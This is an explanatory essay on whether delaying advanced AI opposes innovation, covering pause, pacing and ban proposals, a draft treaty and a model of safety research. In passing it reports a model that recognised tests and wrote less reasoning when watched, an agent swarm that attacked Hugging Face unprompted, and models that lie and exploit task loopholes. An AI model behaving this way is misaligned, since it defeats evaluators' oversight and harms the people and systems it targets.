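# The argument that delaying advanced AI is opposition to innovation

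## What delay proposals ask for, and the two charges against them

The claim that delaying advanced AI amounts to opposing innovation is an objection to proposals to slow, pause or ban work on frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the effort to surpass them. Supporters of the proposals fear that companies will soon build systems that nobody can understand or control. Critics charge that a delay would do little for safety and have large drawbacks, and that the demand for it comes from hostility to new technology in general. The dispute became serious with an open letter in March 2023. By the end of 2026, a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) was in committee in the US Congress, and the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for limits themselves.

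### Pause, pacing and prohibition

A delay is any measure meant to make more capable AI arrive later than it otherwise would. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a related term, "capability restraint", for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He lists two other abilities alongside it: building each new level of capability safely, and forecasting how dangerous the next level will be. In this division, delay mostly gives the other two time to work.

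A pause is a halt to building more capable systems, either for a fixed period or until stated conditions are met, such as a regulator having its rules in place. In practice, it would apply to the few companies that can afford to train a model above some stated size. They would stop new training runs, while the public could keep using the models already on sale.

Pacing slows the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. It would bind the same few companies, through their own promises, an agreement among them or a law. A company might postpone a training run, or wait some weeks before using a new model to help build the next one. Pacing has no fixed end date, and its limits loosen as tests and safeguards improve. An outsider may struggle to tell pacing from ordinary caution, since a company that spends an extra month on testing could call it either one.

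Prohibition is a ban on a class of systems, with no fixed end date. It would bind everyone, including companies and governments that have not yet tried to build them. Under a ban on superintelligence, ordinary AI could keep improving, at least until it came close to the banned class. Some versions would lift the ban once certain conditions hold, and others would make it permanent.

Holding back a finished model makes customers wait, but research inside the company can continue. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities to be similar to those of the suspended models.

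### Three public appeals

The best-known demand for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune a week later, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The online count later reached 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", though the letter contains no method for verifying it. Labs and outside experts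 were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. Critics still dispute the standard of proof those protocols were to meet.

*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarifies some of what the letter left vague. In it, the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring "more powerful" by the computing power used in a training run, and said that most AI research could continue. The institute also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would help to "channel the political will" for it. This concession matters for judging the letter because six months is obviously too short to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and the drafters had not promised to do so.

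The second appeal was the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the same institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The institute's pages give different totals for the number of signatories, the lower of which is above 70,000. The statement sets no threshold for either condition and names no body to decide when they have been met. A reader could therefore take it as a long pause or as a permanent ban, and critics have an interest in the harsher reading. The preamble opens with the hope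 that AI tools will bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

The third proposal came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 names at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to support joint international work on the technology and rules needed to "pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI, and the signatories feared that it could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not call for a slowdown, pause or stop yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also observed.

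Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, on his blog thezvi, lists senior signatories including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of its co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. One estimate that Mowshowitz reprinted, based on LinkedIn headcounts, found that about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its lab DeepMind had signed. The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, thought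 the letter's wording was much too soft.

Two months after the employees asked for the option of slowing down, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to use it, but added that pacing "does not mean halting" training or progress.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The most drastic current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bill combines a pause with a ban, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* details the House text. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial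 Intelligence would adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who recklessly broke some of these provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

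Neither chamber's bill had left committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and in December Sanders said he would revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. By contrast, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard.

The companies had meanwhile begun to make modest commitments of their own. On 30 November Anthropic said that it would postpone pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, and would from then on wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Frank Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reported both measures. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published OpenAI's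 *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. A limit that can rise doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because it resembles a prohibition in any one year and pacing over a longer period.

A group of more than two dozen academics proposes a longer pause that would be harder to undo. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Frontier training would then stop for perhaps ten years, while people kept the AI they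 already had. Nautilus also reports that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, so no government supports the plan.

### The two charges

The cost-benefit charge is that delay is a bad bargain. A rough sum shows where it bites. Delay pays if

g × s × L > w × b

where g is the number of months by which a measure really pushes back a dangerous system; s is safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe; L is what a catastrophe would destroy; w is the number of months that people wait for the benefits of better AI; and b is what a month of those benefits is worth. The sum is crude, since it treats every month as alike, but it separates disagreements that otherwise blur.

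Critics can attack any of the terms. They argue that g shrinks to almost nothing if a rival company or country carries on, and that it also shrinks if unused chips and methods pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends (an "overhang"). They argue that s is tiny when useful research needs the systems that the pause forbids. Even Amodei, who now wants pacing, thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time offered too little to study. And b is large if AI is about to cure diseases, because people would die waiting. A critic can believe that AI is dangerous, and even set L at everything humanity has or will have, and still object if they think g × s is very close to zero.

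The motive charge concerns the people who ask for delay. In its strong form, the critic infers their motive from a pattern of behaviour. The critic observes that campaigners want assurances that nobody could have given in advance about any earlier technology. They also object to what AI would do if it worked perfectly, as well as to what it might do if it failed. The 2023 letter includes the question, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Sanders cites jobs, health and the power of a few companies along with the fate of humanity, and earlier in 2026 he proposed a moratorium on new data centres. The critic concludes that when so many different reasons lead to the same demand, the demand probably came before the reasons. If so, no safety result will ever satisfy the campaigners, and a government that gives way to them over AI should expect the same demand over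 the next technology.

Opposing innovation, in the sense of this charge, means resisting new technology in general. Even a long list of complaints about AI is at best suggestive evidence of that, because a person can have four objections to AI and none to gene therapy or nuclear power.

Either charge can be true while the other is false. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible to allow time for negotiating an international slowdown. Yet he finds one actual delay close to worthless, for reasons unrelated to dislike of technology. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's six-week postponement pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days in his group's model, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the model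 slightly underestimates the gain. In the same model, a compulsory waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. These estimates are uncertain and come from one group.

Someone who opposes technology in general can still be right to support a pause. Suppose a man who distrusts computers, vaccines and microwave ovens signs a petition for one. If a pause would give alignment researchers the months they need, his distrust of other technology doesn't change that. Similarly, someone who had campaigned against every chemical plant in India would still have been right about the one in Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984.

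Motive matters somewhat when evidence is thin. Nobody can measure s precisely, so politicians rely on the judgement of people they trust, and they can fairly trust someone less if that person has been alarmed by every new machine. Such a record reduces the weight of the person's testimony but does not change any term in the sum.

### Who makes the charges

Technology investors, most vocally Marc Andreessen, tend to make both charges. Free-market policy institutes focus on the precautionary principle, which requires a technology's backers to show it is safe before it can go ahead, and on the risk that restrictions would weaken American companies against foreign ones. Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, opposed the 2023 letter because they thought that the fears it described were far-fetched and that a pause would mean a real loss.

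Some critics of a pause accept that the danger is grave. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and several signatories of the employees' letter would agree with him. These critics make the cost-benefit charge against a pause but not against pacing. They can hardly make the motive charge, because other critics now make it against them. Mowshowitz records opponents who attributed the employees' letter to profit or delusion, or grouped its authors with the campaign against data centres. People who build frontier AI for a living are unlikely to hate technology in general, and the suspicion that they want to protect their profits is a separate accusation.

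Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the 2023 letter on different grounds. Its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, but Bender dismissed the letter as hype. In her view it exaggerated what language models could do and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. The campaigners and most of their opponents share the premise she attacked, that frontier AI is becoming powerful enough to be worth either stopping or hurrying. The Future of Life Institute replied that it might be wrong about how near such systems were, and that working on present harms does not rule out working on future ones. Bender's doubt about the models' powers has become harder to sustain since July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do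 so, though her complaint about present harms does not depend on how capable the models are.

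## The safety argument for delay

The case for delay on safety grounds rests on five premises:

1. More capable AI carries a serious chance of irreversible harm.
2. Safety work lags behind capability.
3. Extra time would narrow the gap.
4. Governments or companies can make a delay hold.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

The argument needs all five, and different critics attack different ones.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the fullest denial of the danger. It presents AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies, and predicts that its large effects will take decades to arrive. It also argues that if AI turns out to be normal technology, drastic measures meant to contain superintelligence would make things much worse. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this view, though a defender could answer that OpenAI failed at ordinary containment and that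 ordinary security can fix the problem.

Better evidence that safety work lags comes from Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. It reports that when outside testers examined Astra, an OpenAI model, Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a second-hand account of one model, but good test results are hard to interpret when a model can recognise tests.

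Critics on both sides dispute the premise that extra time would help. Some think researchers can do little until they have dangerous models to study. Others, who would rather ban superintelligence, think alignment is so hard that a year or two would change little. President Trump's objection concerns enforcement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he dismissed the September proposals by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A country that holds this view will not slow down while a rival carries on.

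Some people who take the danger seriously are also unsure whether delay would do more good than harm. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, think in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the US should prepare now for a slowdown. Yet in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. They find good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but think it is much less clear how far this would speed up AI or cause severe harm. They would have the government define dangerous levels of automation in advance, and push companies to shift resources away from the riskiest research only if someone reaches one of those levels.

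### A worldwide halt

The most demanding version of the argument comes in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the US and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable anywhere, while people keep using existing models.

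The drafters distinguish disasters that humanity would probably survive, such as mass unemployment or AI-assisted cyberattacks, from one it might not survive, in which AI becomes capable enough to disempower people permanently. Automated training, rather than line-by-line programming, sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts. The drafters infer that developers will not solve the harder problem of aligning superintelligence before someone builds it.

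This inference is the weakest part of their case, and they admit that they do not fully defend it. Instead they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions, and most respondents gave a lower chance. The survey also supports only the premise that advanced AI is dangerous. Justifying a halt requires an estimate of how much of the 10% risk a halt would remove.

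The drafters want global enforcement because a partial halt would bring only a short delay. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together without other countries, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so the coalition would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and would impose sanctions if those offers failed. As a last resort, its members could disrupt a project.

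Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, controlling the training of new ones is no longer enough, since running the existing one could cause harm. Governments would then have to monitor everyday use as well, which is far more invasive. Waiting also gives AI chips time to spread and states time to build secret facilities.

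The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill. It is also lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so the treaty would ban some training runs of a size already used for publicly available models. To make cheating difficult, anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

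Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. The drafters cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. If a model takes C operations to train today, an equally capable one will take this many after t years:

C / 3ᵗ

At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and would no longer be monitored. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore ban research aimed at more capable general AI, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The projection may overstate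 the problem, since the trend comes from a period when companies could run enormous experiments, which the halt would stop.

The halt has no fixed length. The drafters think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want governments to be ready for it to last decades. Governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed on which methods work, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Many people hope AI could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

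They acknowledge that under a delay the world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments would gain surveillance powers they could abuse. They write that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", and they exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Statements like these are easy to make, but the exemptions would be an odd choice for people who object to new technology as such.

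### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei rejects a halt because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. In his September 2026 essay, he said that two developments had nonetheless persuaded him to slow down.

The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The limit of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and builds its successor without human involvement. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, but METR, an independent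 group that evaluates AI models, made a more direct estimate in November. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, Freedom Bunker reported. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

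The second development was the Hugging Face incident. The economic damage was small, but Amodei worries about a swarm of agents that is equally misaligned but more capable. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is firmer evidence than this forecast, which is a personal judgement. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

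His view of the 2023 letter follows from his belief that researchers need sufficiently capable models to study alignment. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception, so studying their alignment was like doing human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express, he would use the time for alignment, more testing, more reliable operations inside the companies, and interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model.

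If he is right, a month of delay is worth more the closer AI comes to being dangerous, and the best time to slow down is just before it gets there. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can tell in advance when that will be. Both points are plausible, and together they favour slowing down somewhat earlier than the ideal moment, because a company that slows too late cannot undo the mistake.

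Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, companies would embed outside evaluators, giving them desks, badges and laptops so they could check how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Bank supervisors sometimes work in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

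The international agreements would become steadily harder to reach. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Amodei would start with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A full pause would come last, and he considers it unlikely because countries could hardly verify it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises the same objection to the speed limit, because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training an AI system's successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

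In November, Amodei proposed five principles for American law. The details below come largely from Freedom Bunker:

1. Companies would assess the risks before each frontier training run.
2. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
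5. The law would pace the frontier more generally, which the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* describes as limiting the capabilities of advanced models.

Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a made-up example shows why. If a company takes 120 days to build one generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next, five generations take about 233 days. If the company must wait 60 days after each of the first four before building on it, they take about 473 days. The wait doubles the time to the second generation, from 60 days to 120, but stretches the fifth from under 8 days to about 68. A fixed wait therefore has far more effect on explosive progress than on slow progress, which it hardly affects. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic's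 own 14-day wait exempts safety work.

### Four ways to pace

Amodei's speed limit is one of several possible designs. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four options that the US could adopt without waiting for China. The group calls its proposals tentative and offers the figures in them as examples.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Each company would have to use all its computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. Companies would keep earning money, and auditors would have an easy rule to check. But companies could still make their models cheaper to run and stockpile data for later training, so the group treats the pause as a stopgap.

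A looser rule would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies could use the remaining 5% as they liked. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so a company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. If it used that share to improve its models, it would pay for all the work and its competitors could use the results for free. The group would begin with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only if the rule seemed to work.

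Instead of those quotas, a rule could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This resembles Amodei's waiting period but is several times longer. It would mainly constrain companies if self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that have less reason to object. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

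The group's favourite option is a legal limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the law might cap that risk at about 1% a month. Companies could meet the limit with safer methods or better monitoring instead of slowing down. But the estimates would be subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

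The 1% figure is less cautious than it sounds. AI Futures Project derives it from an example in which a full-speed race carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and regulation that keeps the US ahead of China lowers that chance to about 40%. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would together exceed a 40% risk in around 17 months. The group itself notes that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

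The authors disagree about whether to start pacing aggressively now. They all favour immediate trials, and all would pace aggressively once AI could fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. This is longer than the six months in the draft treaty because Chinese companies learn so much from American models.

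### The objection that pacing is too weak

People who want a ban on superintelligence accept that it is dangerous and that safety work lags behind, but doubt that a modest slowdown would close the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Anthropic's whole strategy rests on that claim. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company adopts good safety practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. This works best for a company at the front, but staying there also speeds up everyone else, so Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

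Mowshowitz does not oppose Amodei's legislation as a minimum. He strongly agrees that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. But in *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that most plans for superintelligence amount to letting AI take charge, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it.

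The disagreement depends mainly on how hard alignment is. If a year or two of work on current models would solve most of it, a ban lasting decades would waste an enormous amount. If the problem needs decades, Amodei's waiting period would mostly postpone the disaster. Nobody has evidence that settles this. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI, but thinks technical safety work is well worth doing even if alignment is difficult. He especially emphasizes ensuring that AIs used for alignment research are safe. Scher and colleagues consider relying on AIs for this research an irresponsible gamble.

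On the AI Futures Project's example figures, Mowshowitz is right that national pacing would leave an intolerable risk. But reducing the risk from 75% to 40% would still be very valuable, and no government supports the treaty that might reduce it further.

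## Whether extra time makes AI safer

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. Both expect delay to help but disagree about safety productivity, the s in the cost-benefit sum. If s is close to zero, a ten-year pause adds hardly more safety than a ten-day one.

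### The 2023 argument that a pause would stall research

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought it was dangerous and might even destroy the world. The organisers could find nobody to defend the six-month pause the open letter had asked for. According to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, one reason was that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would have stopped very little.

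The AI researcher Nora Belrose went further and argued that a pause would damage safety research. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have limited alignment researchers to models that, in her view, companies could already align pretty well. She argued that researchers would have been unable to test ideas for controlling stronger models, and would have come to accept plausible but mistaken ideas.

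Belrose thought this had happened once before. Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked mostly from theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff later drafted the treaty for a worldwide halt, led much of this work and, by her account, had since admitted that the work failed. She suspected that the theories had also done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave. The methods she considered successful came later and depended on large models. In the best-known method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce highly rated ones. This made models better behaved and more useful, and Belrose concluded that alignment research could hardly make progress while capability research was paused.

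Daniel Filan objected in the debate that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book from the theoretical period, got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Astral Codex Ten said that Bostrom made some useful theoretical points, but that most of his practical speculations now seemed outdated.

A bigger problem with the historical comparison is that the years before 2020 were not much like a pause. Researchers then had no capable language models to study, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4. The field was also far smaller. Alignment research went badly under those conditions, but that doesn't show it would go badly without a new model every year.

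Belrose's argument about experiments has held up better than her optimism about GPT-4. Other participants, including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, warned that a model might say nice things to the people who had power over it while having different goals. GPT-4 was poorly suited to studying that possibility, but Astra is much better suited because it could often recognise a test. Belrose was therefore right that stronger models expose problems that weaker ones cannot, but the problems exposed so far are close to the ones her critics feared.

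Amodei agrees with her about 2023 but thinks the situation has since reversed. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. His company sells such models, and he doesn't estimate how much a month of studying them would improve safety. If he is right, though, the old objection fails even against a complete halt, because researchers could keep studying existing models after companies stopped training new ones.

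It is harder to know whether lessons from today's models would apply to much more capable ones. This is a problem for Amodei, who compared the 2023 models to bacteria. If superintelligence differs from today's models as much as today's models differ from those of 2023, today's lessons should become less useful too.

### Gan's model of safety research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what different levels of safety productivity would imply. Gan asks whether a regulator can meet both a ceiling on the danger in any month and a deadline, under which no advance in capability may arrive more than a set number of months late. The deadline represents a rival that would take the lead if the regulator's own companies waited too long.

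The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. An AI company divides its computing power among three uses throughout:

- 45% serves customers.
- 50% goes to capability research, which produces stronger models. The models help with this research, so by the end it runs ten times as fast on the same computing power.
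- 5% goes to safety research, which adds to a stock of safety knowledge. Each addition protects every later model as well as the current one.

The company's total computing power doubles every six months.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, a monthly rate that adds up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to an 11% chance of catastrophe. In general, a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The hazard in any month is

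(R + A) × e^(−K)

where R is the danger of running the current model, A is the danger of advancing to a stronger one, and K is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to K halves the hazard, and adding the same amount again halves what remains.

The risk from running a dangerous model (R) builds up with time, because each extra month gives the model more opportunity to do harm. The risk from developing stronger models (A) builds up with progress, because each step produces a model whose properties nobody yet knows. A company takes the same risks at each step whether it advances quickly or slowly. A pause in development therefore stops A from building up while R continues to grow.

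If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because the company still takes every risk it would have taken and spends longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's example, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points when safety research achieves nothing. The safety argument for a steady slowdown like this depends entirely on what researchers learn in the extra months.

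#### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He treats the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start and asks how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that much.

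A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Suppose each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a level of productivity Gan calls the "fitted" value. After twelve months, the hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the first model during the pause adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance.

Gan's model assumes that extra time makes AI safer, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. The 75% and 40% are one group's judgments, and treating the 40% as a year-long pause is Gan's own interpretation. The model is useful for working out how productive safety research must be for a given promise to be possible, and how much goes wrong if it is less productive.

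### Whether a regulator can keep both promises

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. This is slightly looser than the 1% cap that the AI Futures Project offers as an example. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe within one month about 94% likely. The minimum productivity then follows in four steps:

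1. The unprotected hazard of 2.82 is about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must halve it about 5.8 times, since log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8.
2. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, that is 20 times the usual share, but diminishing returns make the research only 2.74 times as fast. At that speed and the fitted productivity, one halving takes 2.9 months.
3. All the halvings together take at least 17.2 months (the unrounded figures give this total).
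4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 months of delay, so 30 months are available. Both promises can hold only if productivity is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

A regulator who cannot rule out a productivity of half the fitted value therefore cannot honestly make both promises, whatever rule it writes.

The same arithmetic clarifies the quarrel over how long a delay should last. If p is productivity as a fraction of the fitted value, the shortest time in which the company can reach the final model without breaking the ceiling is

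17.2 / p months

This is nearly three years at half the fitted productivity, almost six at a quarter, and more than 14 at a tenth. Amodei's year or two, Lifland's many years and the treaty drafters' decades could all be sensible answers for different values of p. According to Astral Codex Ten, David Manheim took part in the 2023 debate and came away similarly convinced that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions about alignment and much less in their values.

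#### A plan that would work

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but might not be enough, because the calculation assumes the company can spend all its computing power on safety for 30 months, which would leave none for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a plan that a company could carry out.

In his plan, the company spends the first 12 months only on safety research. It then develops its models along the same path it would have followed at full speed, but one year later. Because its computing power quadruples each year, it has four times as much at every stage as it would have had without the delay. It can therefore do the same development work with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and put the other 87.5% into safety.

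Both promises hold under this plan if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a better plan would succeed. The 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed assumes the fitted productivity. At half that productivity, the risk is 93.5%.

In exchange for this large fall in risk, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and they get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is only 13% because computing power keeps doubling, which makes five years of full-speed services worth nearly 14 times the first two years. A company or a government seems very unlikely to accept two and a half years without service based on a model like this.

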